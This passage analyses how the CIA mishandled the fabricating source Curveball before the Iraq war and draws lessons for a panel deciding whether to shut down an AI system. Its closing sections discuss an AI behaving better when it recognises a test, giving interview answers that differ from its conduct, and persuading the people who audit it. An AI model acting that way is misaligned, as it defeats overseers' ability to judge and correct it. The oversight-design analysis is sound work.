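The commission observed that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when people put it in writing and as it rose through the CIA. The table shows how officials worded their doubts at each stage.

| Date | Who told whom | Form | What they said about Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2002 | The BND's representative to Drumheller | Spoken | He was "crazy" and might be "a fabricator" |
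| 19 December 2002 | Henoch to operations officers | E-mail | He had possibly been "embellishing, a bit" |
| 20 December 2002 | McLaughlin's assistant, in a draft for briefing McLaughlin | Memorandum | "Legitimate questions" remained |
| Around the end of January 2003 | Drumheller to the officer protecting sources | Spoken | The Germans thought him a "flake" |
| 3 February 2003 | Drumheller's division to McLaughlin's assistant | E-mail | The Germans "cannot vouch for the validity" of his information |
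| 4 February 2003 | Drumheller to Tenet, who denies it | Spoken | The German reporting "has problems" |

The commission did not explain why the written versions were milder, but two reasons seem likely. The strongest evidence was a private remark that the Germans had promised to deny, so an officer who repeated it in an official message might have had to defend it alone. Henoch and Drumheller also had no proof that Curveball was lying. They knew that he was unverified and unstable, and "cannot vouch for" was an accurate way to put that. The cautious wording was defensible, but someone who read nothing else would not have guessed what the doubters were saying aloud.

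A second problem was that managers kept sending the doubts back to WINPAC. The assistant relied on the analyst he thought knew the case best, and Henoch says that Pavitt told her to leave the judgement to the analysts. McLaughlin asked WINPAC for reassurance, and the deputy chief of the task force assumed that it had dealt with the doctor's concerns. Deferring to the analysts would have been sensible on most questions, because they had read nearly a hundred reports and knew far more about germ weapons than Henoch did. But Henoch was questioning Curveball's honesty, and judging sources was her directorate's job. She was also questioning the analysts' judgement, which they were badly placed to review themselves.

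The assistant may have been confused about who the analyst was. When the commission interviewed him in 2005, he wrongly remembered her as an officer of the Counterproliferation Division. If he already believed this in 2002, he would have thought two operations officers were disagreeing about a source, when one of them was an analyst who had never handled a source.

A shutdown panel could make the same mistake by asking the interviewer who knows an AI system best to resolve a colleague's doubts about it. If the colleague's complaint is that the interviewer has become too trusting, the interviewer may be the wrong person to ask, even if they know the transcripts thoroughly.

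The doubters also did not know how much depended on Curveball. Drumheller, Pavitt and Kappes all said they did not know this when they first heard the doubts, and Pavitt and Kappes said they learned the extent of it only after the war. Because the October estimate attributed its judgement on mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", even a reader with access to the secret version could have thought that one bad source would not matter much. McLaughlin's assistant and the WINPAC analysts did know how important Curveball was, but the analysts trusted him, and the assistant accepted their judgement.

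This excuse covers only the time before the two men understood Curveball's importance. By Drumheller's own account, he understood it before Powell spoke, and the doctor's e-mail shows that the doctor did too. Both men then raised the matter once more with someone above them and took it no further. Prados quotes the memoirs of Valerie Plame Wilson, who worked in the Counterproliferation Division. She recalled the dismay of officers there as they watched the speech on television, and wrote that it was "widely known" that Curveball was not a credible source.

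## What finally exposed him, and could it have been done before the war?

Three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors searched the warehouse where Curveball said he had helped build a germ truck. They saw that no truck could have driven through it the way he had described. Over the following year, American investigators tracked down his supposed colleagues, his personnel file and records of his travels. A CIA officer questioned him only after that, when most of the analysts had already stopped believing him.

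### The inspectors at Djerf al-Nadaf

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. On 8 February 2003 an American-led team of germ-weapons specialists spent three and a half hours at Djerf al-Nadaf. According to the Los Angeles Times, they found the doors locked, so Rocco Casagrande, a microbiologist, climbed on a UN vehicle and crawled in through a metal flap in the wall, over a heap of corn. He scraped residue from cracks in the floor and holes in the wall, and took another sample from a discarded shower basin outside. That afternoon he tested all five samples for bacterial and viral DNA, and the results were negative.

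The building was better evidence than the five samples, which could not rule out an accident that had supposedly happened more than four years earlier. Curveball had said that trucks could enter at either end, but a British inspector found no garage doors there, and a solid wall six feet high ran around most of the building. Satellite pictures had shown this wall for years, but most American analysts thought it was temporary because the Iraqis had once broken through part of it and rebuilt it. The WMD Commission wrote in *Case Study* that analysts did not learn that the wall was solid until after the invasion, although the inspector had seen it in February.

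UN teams also searched the other sites Curveball had named, where they questioned managers, seized documents and used ground-penetrating radar. A press statement from the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear agency, records that a biological team inspected Djerf al-Nadaf again at the end of February. On 7 March the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that inspectors looking for mobile germ factories had seen food-testing laboratories, workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity so far, according to the UN text of his speech. The invasion began two weeks later.

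The February visit was not enough to prove that Curveball had lied, although the Los Angeles Times wrote that it was long enough to do so. The agencies already thought that Iraq had moved the trucks, and someone could have covered up old doorways. Later visits ruled most of this out. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) went to the site six times and found that the ends of the building were continuous sheet metal, with no sign of alteration. The walls outside had been there by 1997. At Al Ahrar, another of his sites, the doorways were too low for trucks of the size he had described. The group noted, however, that someone had changed the inside of the Djerf al-Nadaf building in 1999, so it might have missed other alterations.

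The inspectors had found a serious mistake in Curveball's description of the only site he claimed to know firsthand. That was enough reason to ask him about it before the war, but there is no sign that anyone did.

### What people in Baghdad said about him

In early summer 2003, a team of American analysts went to Iraq to examine the two captured trailers. They also looked for the people Curveball had named as colleagues. One analyst told the commission that these people "all consistently denied knowing anything about this project."

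Denials like these are weak evidence, because an engineer who had worked on germ weapons might have feared prosecution. The Iraq Survey Group could not tell whether the evasive engineers were hiding this project or something else. But none of the supposed designers knew who Curveball was. People hiding a secret programme would have had much less reason to deny knowing a junior engineer than to deny the programme itself.

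Iraqi officials' behaviour after Powell's speech also counted against the story. A former CIA official who helped question them after the war told the Los Angeles Times that they had "scoured the country for trailers" in a panic, afraid that the claim was true and unable to explain it. If the government had been hiding the trailers, at least some of these officials should have known where they were.

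In September the analysts interviewed several of Curveball's supervisors, who confirmed that his office had dismissed him in 1995. His friends and relatives said the same, and his personnel file showed it. The dismissal was more damaging than the wall, because an analyst could suppose that Curveball had misremembered one building, but if he had lost his job before the secret work began, he had no way of knowing any of what he claimed.

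Childhood friends also told investigators that he was a "great liar", and his college roommate called him a "congenital liar". His former bosses said that the CIA had fallen for "water cooler gossip". An officer vetting a source would want to hear such opinions before relying on him, though they don't prove that his account of the trucks was false.

A CIA analyst whom the newspaper called "Jerry" led the unit that investigated Curveball, having championed his reports at WINPAC. David Kay, who ran the weapons search, said Jerry and a colleague had been "true believers" who knew every detail in the file. They broke off the investigation and flew back to Washington to explain how wrong the reports were. Their change of mind is stronger evidence than a sceptic's verdict would have been, because they had staked their own work on Curveball and had good reason to interpret the evidence in his favour.

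By January 2004 the CIA also had travel records showing that Curveball was outside Iraq from July to December 1998 and left again in March 1999 under his real name. This contradicted what he had told the Germans. It also meant he could not have been present at the fatal accident, which he had dated to the autumn of 1998. The records matched the itineraries his relatives had supplied. Relatives might misremember a journey or lie about it, but the records were made years before anyone was arguing about Curveball. Most of the analysts who still believed him now stopped.

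### Three days in Pullach

In mid-March 2004 a CIA officer met Curveball at the BND's headquarters in Pullach, outside Munich. According to the Los Angeles Times, the officer was fluent in German, was good at working with reluctant sources and saw Curveball alone. He went over the story detail by detail, pointed out contradictions and showed Curveball satellite pictures of the sites.

The CIA summarised the result in a memorandum, *CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, which it had to declassify in 2017. According to the memorandum, the questioning lasted three days and the officer confronted Curveball with information the Iraq Survey Group had gathered in Baghdad. Tyler Drumheller, whom the officer telephoned every night, remembered the calls going on for at least a week. The three days may not have been consecutive, or Drumheller may have misremembered.

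Curveball never confessed. When the officer challenged him, he mumbled, said he did not know, or suggested that the officer was wrong or that somebody had doctored the photograph. He could not or would not explain how trucks had passed through the wall. As the evidence piled up, he "just shrugged, and didn't say anything," Drumheller told the newspaper.

The CIA concluded from his answers and his manner that his account of events after 1995 was unreliable. It wrote that his demeanour strongly suggested a "well rehearsed story", and that it was certain he had no direct access to Djerf al-Nadaf after May 1997. It probably chose that date because satellite pictures showed the wall in place that month, and a man who did not know about the wall had presumably not been there since the Iraqis built it.

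If so, the CIA could have reached its firmest conclusion without meeting him. In 2001, at the BND's request, Curveball had made a model and detailed sketches of the site. They left out the wall and showed trailers moving in and out of the buildings. The analysts had the pictures and knew about the discrepancy, but they were unwilling to conclude that he was the one who was wrong.

The CIA still could not say how Curveball had put his story together. He might have invented all of it from his training as a chemical engineer, or he might have seen some design documents and added details about real people and organisations. The agency could not rule out that someone had coached him, and it wrote that it could not resolve the matter unless he admitted that he had lost his access. It planned to keep questioning him to find out whether any part of his account was true.

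The memorandum also shows that his account had influenced the CIA's assessment of the captured trailers. The agency had judged that they were probably germ factories largely because they resembled the plants he described. Its analysts were now unsure what the trailers were for, but still thought they could produce germ agents after minor changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concluded that the trailers were unsuitable for this and were probably meant for a chemical process such as making hydrogen.

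In his 2005 memorandum, Jacoby, the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, gave three reasons for the two agencies' finding that Curveball was a fabricator. Iraqi scientists and engineers had contradicted him, the sites did not match his descriptions, and his behaviour during the questioning suggested that he was not telling the truth. Only his behaviour was new evidence; investigators had already gathered the rest in Iraq.

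### Why the recall took until May 2004

The CIA had strong evidence against Curveball for about seven months before it recalled his reports. Kay said the CIA gave him a windowless office without a working telephone after he told Tenet in December 2003 that Curveball was a liar. Tenet heard about the investigators' findings in a briefing on 4 February 2004, nearly a year after Powell's speech. The commission wrote that even then, CIA management was reluctant to admit that Curveball was a fabricator.

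The CIA's inspector general, who reviewed WINPAC's work later in 2004, gave three main reasons for the delay in correcting the analysis. Senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work first, the agency was still trying to get access to Curveball, and the managers of WINPAC's germ-weapons group were struggling to reconcile strong differences among their analysts. The senior managers feared that if they disowned Curveball, direct questioning might later support his story.

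WINPAC analysts gave the commission a less flattering explanation. They said their managers worried about how a retreat would look to the "Seventh Floor", where the CIA's leaders worked, and to "downtown", which presumably meant the White House and the rest of the government. Jerry's treatment supports their account. According to the Los Angeles Times, his office director accused him of "making waves", and the CIA eventually transferred him and his colleague out of WINPAC. Hamish Killip and Rod Barton, British and Australian weapons experts who had worked on the search in Iraq, resigned because they thought the agency was refusing to admit its mistakes.

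The inspector general's reasons explain part of the delay. In November 2003 it made sense to want to hear Curveball's side. By the end of January that made much less sense, because nothing he said in Pullach could show that he was in Iraq in the autumn of 1998. The CIA could also have warned readers that the source was in doubt while it investigated, without either standing by the reports or recalling them. An official familiar with the briefing told the newspaper that the agency had advised Bush of "problems with the sourcing" in the autumn of 2003, so it evidently thought the president needed to know.

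The managers also applied a double standard. The CIA had relied on Curveball for more than three years without meeting him, but once the evidence was against him, it wanted to meet him before withdrawing his reports.

After Pullach, it took more than a month to track down and recall all the reports. The May notice said that Curveball had lost his claimed access in 1995 and "appears to be fabricating". The agencies had no electronic system for tracing which assessments and briefings had used which sources, so a reader who learned that the reports were worthless might still not know which later judgements depended on them. The CIA's public paper on the trailers was still on its website in November 2005, and a spokesman said it was part of the historical record.

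### What each test required

Some of the tests needed Curveball himself and others needed access to Iraq, but the comparison with satellite pictures needed neither.

| Test | When it happened | What it required | Possible before March 2003? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing his model of Djerf al-Nadaf with satellite pictures | 2001 | Neither the man nor Iraq | Yes, and analysts explained away the result |
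| Searching the site | February 2003 | Access to Iraq | Yes, but the search came after Powell's speech |
| Interviewing supervisors, colleagues and relatives, and finding his personnel file | Summer and autumn 2003 | Access to Iraq and witnesses who could speak freely | Hardly |
| Checking his travel records | By January 2004 | Depends on who held the records | Unclear |
| Confronting him with the evidence | March 2004 | Access to the man | Only if the BND agreed |

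The interviews in Baghdad did the most damage to Curveball's story, and they were the hardest to arrange before the invasion. Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on the UN's terms. An inspector who asked for Curveball's file or visited his parents would also have revealed to the Iraqi government who was talking to the Germans. The CIA believed his relatives would die if that happened.

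The commission did not say whose travel records the CIA obtained. If they were Iraqi border records, they were probably unavailable until the invasion. If another country held them, the BND might have been able to request them as early as 2000 and disprove the accident story before it reached Washington. But the BND would have needed a reason to look, and according to the Los Angeles Times it never tried to check Curveball's background.

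The inspectors could have searched Djerf al-Nadaf once they were back in Iraq. If they had gone there in December or January, Powell's team could have learned about the missing doors while it was still working on the speech. The satellite comparison was even easier, and it had already produced the right answer two years before the war. But the analysts explained that answer away, and someone had to visit the site to show that their explanation was wrong.

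### Would a meeting have exposed him?

The events of March 2004 seem to show that direct questioning would have exposed Curveball before the war. A good officer spent three days with him and became convinced that he was lying, and the commission wrote that the questioning removed any remaining doubts. If the BND had agreed to the CIA's request to question him in the autumn of 2002, he might have been exposed in time to prevent the damage caused by the National Intelligence Estimate.

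But questioning Curveball face to face would probably not have been enough to expose him. The BND had already questioned him for about twenty months, with two case officers and a team of scientists, without reaching a clear verdict. Its Washington representative apparently thought he was probably a fabricator, yet the service continued to back his reports officially.

The American doctor who took Curveball's blood offered one explanation when he said that the case officer had "fallen in love with his asset". An interviewer that attached to a source would tend to excuse his mistakes and avoid questions that might embarrass him. The doctor's impression fits the BND's long patience with Curveball, but he admitted it was an opinion and he had nothing else to base it on. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because other BND officers worked on the case and some had doubts.

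The moodiness and memory lapses the BND saw in Curveball were also hard to interpret, because they showed that he was under strain but not whether he was lying. A former British official who worked on the case thought he must have been "scared out of his mind" that the Germans would discover his visa scam and that his lies would help to start a war. But Curveball also worried about his parents and wife in Baghdad and his future in Germany, as an honest refugee would have.

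A bigger problem was that the BND had little to compare his answers with. Its scientists could judge whether a tank or a pump would work as he described, and he knew enough engineering to satisfy them. Unlike the CIA officer in Pullach, they did not know that he had lost his job in 1995 or that he had been abroad in 1998.

American analysts knew about the wall in 2001, when the BND was still talking to Curveball, so a BND officer could have asked him about it without an American flying to Munich. The officer could have asked him to mark every wall and gate on his model and then shown him the picture. CIA analysts could have put the same question in writing in the autumn of 2002. No published account shows that anybody asked him about the wall before the war.

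Even this might not have exposed him. In 2004 he suggested that a photograph was doctored. He could have said the same in 2002, or claimed that the wall was temporary, as the analysts themselves believed. Such answers no longer worked in Pullach, because investigators had examined the wall from the ground and the officer had several other facts that contradicted his account.

The choice of questioner would also have mattered. An officer from Drumheller's division would have arrived suspicious, while an analyst from WINPAC would probably have asked more about fermenters and would have got convincing answers. When somebody showed Curveball photographs of the captured trailers after the invasion, he readily said he recognised some of the parts.

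A meeting in late 2002 would therefore probably have shaken the CIA's confidence in him, especially if a sceptic had conducted it. The agency would have been much less likely to declare him a fabricator before Powell spoke. But judging him unreliable might still have kept his claims out of the speech, which was all the doubters at the CIA were asking for.

Without independent evidence, questioning is most useful for finding out exactly what a source is claiming. MI6 learned that Curveball had described a liquid slurry, not dried agent, only when it met him after the war. An American who had spoken to him in 2000 could have asked whether he saw the accident or heard about it, which would have prevented much of the later confusion. A questioner can also get a source to commit to details that someone else can check, as the BND did when it had Curveball build the model. But a rehearsed liar may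 answer as well as an honest man with a good memory, so good answers should do little to increase trust in a source.

An honest source and a liar are easier to tell apart once the questioner has evidence of his own. An honest engineer might have explained that the wall had a gate, or that his office had taken him back after dismissing him, and investigators could then have checked what he said. Curveball had no such explanation and did not know how much the officer had already learned. Interviewers who study an AI system's logs before questioning it have the same advantage. If they have only its answers, they are in the BND's position, and more months of conversation may not help much.

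## Was the lack of access the main cause of the failure?

The lack of access helped Curveball's story survive, but it was probably not the main reason American intelligence was wrong about Iraq. The agencies made similar mistakes with evidence they could examine, and their analysts discounted doubts from people who had met Curveball. Investigators and scholars have put more weight on the analysts' assumptions, careless methods, or political leaders who had already chosen war.

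The answer also depends on which failure is meant. Curveball was the main cause of the judgement that Iraq had biological weapons, but he probably did not cause the invasion.

### What the official inquiries blamed

The WMD Commission wrote in *Case Study* that the BND's refusal "seriously undermined" the Americans' ability to judge Curveball's reliability, but it did not accept this as an excuse for failing to check him. It gave their heavy reliance on him as the primary reason for the error about biological weapons, and questioned whether they should have based such a broad conclusion on one man they had never met. The Commission thought CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because his stories matched what they already believed.

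The best evidence that prior belief in the weapons was the main cause is how the agencies treated sources who told them the truth. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left. One added that Iraq would never admit this because it would be "tantamount to suicide" in the Middle East. Intelligence officers were so sure the weapons existed that they took such statements for disinformation. Officers who dismissed true reports might also have interpreted an interview with Curveball to fit their belief.

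The Senate Intelligence Committee put more emphasis on poor methods. Kerr (2004) reported in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee concluded the main judgements in the October 2002 estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports. The committee also described a "collective presumption" that Iraq had the weapons, so its explanation overlaps with the commission's. The presumption led analysts to see weak evidence as strong, and because their methods were careless, they did not catch the mistake.

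The committee also pointed to a wider lack of access. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the United States had no human source in Iraq who knew about the suspected weapons programmes. With informants of their own, the agencies would have depended less on Curveball. But the commission noted that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to give up weapons, and thought doubts would have remained even if one of them had talked.

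### Errors where access was no obstacle

The table, drawn from *Case Study*, shows that the agencies did no better with evidence they could examine directly. This suggests that the BND's refusal was not the main cause of the failure.

| Claim about Iraq | Main evidence | Could Americans examine it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Aluminium tubes | Yes | Army specialists called the tubes too precise for rockets without knowing the specifications of Iraq's own rockets |
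| It was seeking uranium from Niger | Reports based on documents about a sale | From October 2002 | The documents were forged, and the CIA did not check them for months |
| It had added to its chemical weapons | Satellite pictures of activity at ammunition depots | Yes | Analysts mistook ordinary military traffic for the movement of chemical weapons |
| It had germ factories on trucks | Curveball | No | He was lying |

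The Niger documents should have been easy to expose. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The UN's nuclear agency recognised the forgery as soon as it reviewed its copies.

The satellite pictures misled analysts for a different reason. The United States more than doubled its photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had grown. They saw more activity in the pictures and concluded that Iraq was doing more, but much of the increase may have come from the extra photography.

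The four errors were partly connected, because Curveball also influenced the chemical judgement. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports "pushed" them the other way, because they reasoned that a government hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. An interview that discredited Curveball might therefore have partly corrected the chemical judgement as well, but not the mistake about the tubes, which had nothing to do with him.

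A shutdown panel with full access to an AI system's logs could repeat that mistake if it decided too early what the logs meant. Letting the panel talk with the system would not correct this.

### Would better methods have changed the conclusion?

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had advised the CIA and studied the Iraq failure for the government, doubted that better methods would have led to the right answer. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he accepted that the analysts had made serious, avoidable mistakes, but argued that avoiding them would have made the analysts less certain and would not have led them to "a fundamentally different conclusion".

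In his view, a good estimate would have stated that Iraq probably had active weapons programmes and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons, and that much of the support for this came from Iraq's past behaviour rather than recent evidence. He compared the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but too weak for a criminal conviction.

His main reason was that the wrong answer was far more plausible than the right one. Saddam had built such weapons before, had used chemical ones, and had obstructed inspectors even though this did his country great harm. Investigators later concluded that Saddam had given up the weapons but wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have them. They also concluded that some of his scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger.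 An analyst who had suggested this in 2002 would have struggled to convince anyone.

Jervis also accused the Senate committee of treating wrong answers as proof of bad reasoning, and asked whether it would have written the same report if the weapons had been found. This is a good test, and some of the official criticism passes it. Using a known fabricator, or presenting one man's reports as coming from several sources, would have been a mistake even if Iraq had owned mobile biological weapons labs. The committee's complaint that analysts went beyond their direct evidence is weaker, because intelligence analysts nearly always have to infer.

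Some of the better methods he recommended did not require a meeting with Curveball. Analysts could have asked what else they should be seeing if the story were true. Trucks that brewed germs would have needed safety measures, for example, but the agencies had no evidence of any. The agencies also tried hard to reach Iraqi scientists around the world, but did not think enough about how little this produced.

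His argument is more convincing for Iraq's weapons as a whole than for biological weapons alone. He thought that without Curveball the agencies would almost certainly have said that Iraq was seeking the ability to make germ weapons. They could have said little about how large the programme was or whether any stocks existed. That would have been a much weaker claim than stating with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons. Checking a source properly is one of the better methods, so better methods could have changed the conclusion about biological weapons as well as the confidence behind it.

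### Was the judgement political?

Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, thought the public debate had focused on the wrong failure. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that the Bush administration had decided on war for reasons other than the intelligence, chiefly a wish to shake up Middle Eastern politics, and then used intelligence to justify the decision in public. Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's head of European operations, made much the same argument after he retired.

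Pillar's best evidence is his statement, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006), that no policymaker in the administration requested an assessment of Iraq from him until a year into the war. Congress, not the White House, asked for the October 2002 estimate.

*Case Study* shows that the White House requested an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, and that the agencies began it without first preparing a secret estimate. A government that was still undecided would more naturally have asked for the secret estimate first.

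The demand for a public paper also made the secret estimate less careful. When officials later tried to make the two texts consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's main judgements, which helps to explain why it sounded more certain than some of its own analysts intended. The commission treated the change as a flaw in the drafting process, and there is no evidence that anyone cut the words to please the White House.

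It is harder to say whether politics changed what the analysts believed. The commission found no evidence that it had, because every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement under political pressure. Pillar replied that the inquiries had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had forced them to change their judgements, and that political influence is seldom so blatant. By his account, analysts knew war was coming and felt "a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction".

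Jervis reports that a member of the Senate committee's staff said they could not find anyone who had felt pushed, and that Richard Kerr, who had led one of the CIA's internal reviews, answered, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

Some of the commission's own evidence supports Pillar. WINPAC analysts said that their managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not. The Energy Department rejected the claim that the aluminium tubes were for nuclear work, yet agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts denied any political pressure, but said that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding it.

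There are good reasons, though, to think that politics did not create the belief in Iraq's weapons. As Jervis points out, the administration also pushed the agencies to find a close relationship between Saddam and al-Qaeda, and the agencies refused to endorse one. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed in the weapons, but this is weaker evidence because the services had shared much of their information and could easily have shared the same errors. The timing is better evidence, since Curveball's reports first led the American agencies to raise their assessment of Iraq's biological threat in 2000, when Bill Clinton was still president.

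Pillar did not claim that politics had caused the main error. At a 2006 discussion, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, the moderator asked how the agencies' picture would have differed without political influence. On weapons, Pillar expected changes of wording and emphasis but no "fundamental differences in the judgments". He and Jervis disagreed about how much political influence there had been, but they nearly agreed on how little the weapons judgments would have changed without it.

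Political influence was probably strongest in the last months before the invasion. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no evidence that it had restarted its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, but the American and British agencies did not reassess their views. Jervis suspects that people stopped looking closely at the evidence once they saw that their governments were committed to war. The CIA official who told a doubting colleague that war was coming whatever Curveball had said may have been one of them. Even if the CIA had interviewed Curveball in January 2003, it would have had little desire to reopen the question.

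### What the inquiries did not examine

The commission's mandate covered the intelligence agencies, not how elected officials used the agencies' work. Cirincione (2005), in *You Can’t Handle the Truth*, complained that it had not questioned the president, Vice-President Dick Cheney or, apparently, any senior official outside the agencies. The commission therefore could not say what had happened at Cheney's repeated meetings with CIA officials.

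The Senate committee's first report had a similar gap. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but three Democratic members disagreed. According to Kerr, they thought officials had applied pressure through their public statements and by repeatedly asking analysts to revise their work. Cheney, for example, had said that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons before the agencies finished their estimate. The committee postponed judging whether intelligence supported such statements until a second phase, which the Los Angeles Times described in November 2005 as "long-stalled".

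Cirincione also asked why the same managers, using the same methods, had produced more cautious estimates before 2002. For biological weapons, Curveball's reports explain much of the change, because the agencies' judgements had been growing firmer since he began reporting. But his reports do not explain why the agencies finally said that Iraq "has" such weapons, since he had supplied nothing new in the previous year.

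Cirincione's other main evidence was that the CIA had forced two analysts out of WINPAC for challenging its claims, one about Curveball and the other about chemical weapons. Both did so after the invasion, so their treatment is better evidence of the agency's reluctance to admit the error than of how it made the error.

The commission's evidence on access has another gap, because it interviewed neither Curveball nor the Germans who handled him, the Los Angeles Times reported. This does little to weaken its findings about American conduct, which rest on internal documents and interviews with hundreds of current and former American officials. For instance, Defense HUMINT had admitted that it did not vet Curveball, and German testimony could not have changed that fact.

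The gap matters more for what Curveball had claimed, what the BND had warned and why it had refused access, because the commission had mainly American records and recollections of these matters. It could not ask the Germans whether Curveball had exaggerated his own role or someone had exaggerated it when summarizing his claims. It also heard only Drumheller's account of the lunch in Georgetown.

The BND officers also knew best how little face-to-face questioning of Curveball had achieved. But much of the commission's evidence for the value of meeting him came from the CIA's interview in 2004, after the discoveries in Baghdad. The commission may therefore have overestimated how much access alone would have helped.

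### Did Curveball cause the war?

Curveball did more than anyone else to produce the judgement that Iraq had biological weapons, but that judgement did not make war inevitable. Pillar observed that the Clinton administration and most Western governments had also believed in Iraq's weapons. Many who shared this belief thought that sanctions and inspections could contain Saddam. The Bush administration held much the same view of Iraq's weapons but drew a different conclusion.

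The order of events also suggests that the estimate mattered little to the decision, since the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it. Neither President Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, read the whole document at the time, according to *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* on the political science blog Duck of Minerva.

Bush later said he would have invaded even if he had known the truth about the weapons. Jervis warns that people are poor judges of what they would have done with different information, but thinks Bush's claim is essentially correct. Jervis believes Bush began moving towards war in the winter of 2001–02, and that new intelligence would not have stopped him after that.

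The best argument for giving Curveball a larger role is that Bush still needed support. Jervis thinks that Powell, many Democrats and many members of Britain's Labour Party overcame their reluctance only because they believed Iraq's weapons were a growing threat. With better information they might have refused, and Bush would have found it harder to go to war. But they would have needed to learn the truth about all of Iraq's weapons. Exposing Curveball would not have discredited the nuclear claim, which probably frightened many of them most. Curveball made it easier to win support for the war, but it would probably have happened without him.

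### How much each explanation accounts for

The analysts' assumptions were the main cause of the intelligence failure. They affected the nuclear, chemical and biological judgements, and they explain why so many warnings about Curveball made so little difference. Poor methods account for much of the rest, because nobody vetted him properly and the estimate did not make clear how much depended on him. Politics best explains the decision to invade, and it also explains some of the certainty in the estimate and the failure to reconsider it in early 2003. The lack of access mattered mainly to the biological judgement, because it removed an obvious check on Curveball, the most important source for that judgement.

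If the BND had let Americans question Curveball in 2000 and nothing else had changed, the interviewer would probably have come from Defense HUMINT, which did not think checking sources was its job. Curveball would have answered most technical questions well. The American reports would probably have been more accurate about what he claimed, but not about whether it was true.

But the meeting could also have made matters worse. If the interviewer had believed Curveball, the agencies could have told Congress that one of their own officers had met him and found him credible. Even if the interviewer had doubted him, WINPAC's analysts might have explained away those doubts, as they did those of the American doctor who met him that May.

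A meeting with a sceptic in the autumn of 2002 might have kept the eyewitness out of Powell's speech, but it would probably have come too late for the estimate, which went to press in early October. Most analysts would still have believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the invasion would probably have gone ahead.

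## How does an AI system behind a firewall differ from a defector as a source?

In some ways an AI system is much easier to check than Curveball was. Interviewers can ask it the same question hundreds of times from the same starting point, keep a complete record, and partly examine the computation behind an answer. In other ways it is harder to check, because its answers in an interview may not match what it does at work, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. A firewall stops the system from arguing with the panel directly, which recent research on persuasion gives good reasons to want, but it doesn't make the system any easier or harder to check.

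### The case for keeping the panel out of the room

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, exchanged messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured how much further these people's opinions moved than those of a comparison group that had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

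| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | The 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI system that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI system gave about 15 pence more, on average, than those who had talked with professional canvassers. Hackenburg and his co-authors also warn that an AI system with bad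 aims could sway the people whose job is to audit it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) seems at first to be evidence to the contrary. In the experiment, 3,160 American voters received a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began covertly arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

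The covert version failed mainly because it rarely had a chance to persuade. The researchers added news stories and suggested topics to steer people towards economics, but 40% of those assigned to the covert chatbot still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A shutdown hearing would be much more like the open conversation, because the system's fate would be the only subject.

The covert result is more useful for assessing a gap in any firewall. Panel members probably use AI assistants in their ordinary work, and a ban on talking with the system under investigation would not stop that. The experiment suggests that occasional covert remarks from an assistant would have little effect. The result is less reassuring if a panel member asks an assistant for help with the case file, because that person would raise the subject all day.

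Neither experiment tested anything like a shutdown panel. The participants were judging public policies, not the persuader's honesty, and most had only a short conversation to go on. Panel members would have logs and colleagues, and would expect a system facing shutdown to plead its case. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, but a panel can hardly wait that long to decide about a system that may be dangerous. These results are a good reason to take the risk of persuasion seriously, but they don't show how large it would be for a trained panel.

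### Who plays which part

The people in the Curveball case have rough equivalents in an arrangement with a firewall.

| In the Curveball case | Behind a firewall | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | The AI system | He described a weapons programme, while the system describes its own conduct |
| The BND officers who questioned him | The interviewers | The BND worked for another government |
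| Defense HUMINT, which translated and condensed the German summaries | Whoever writes the summaries | The panel can ask for the original record |
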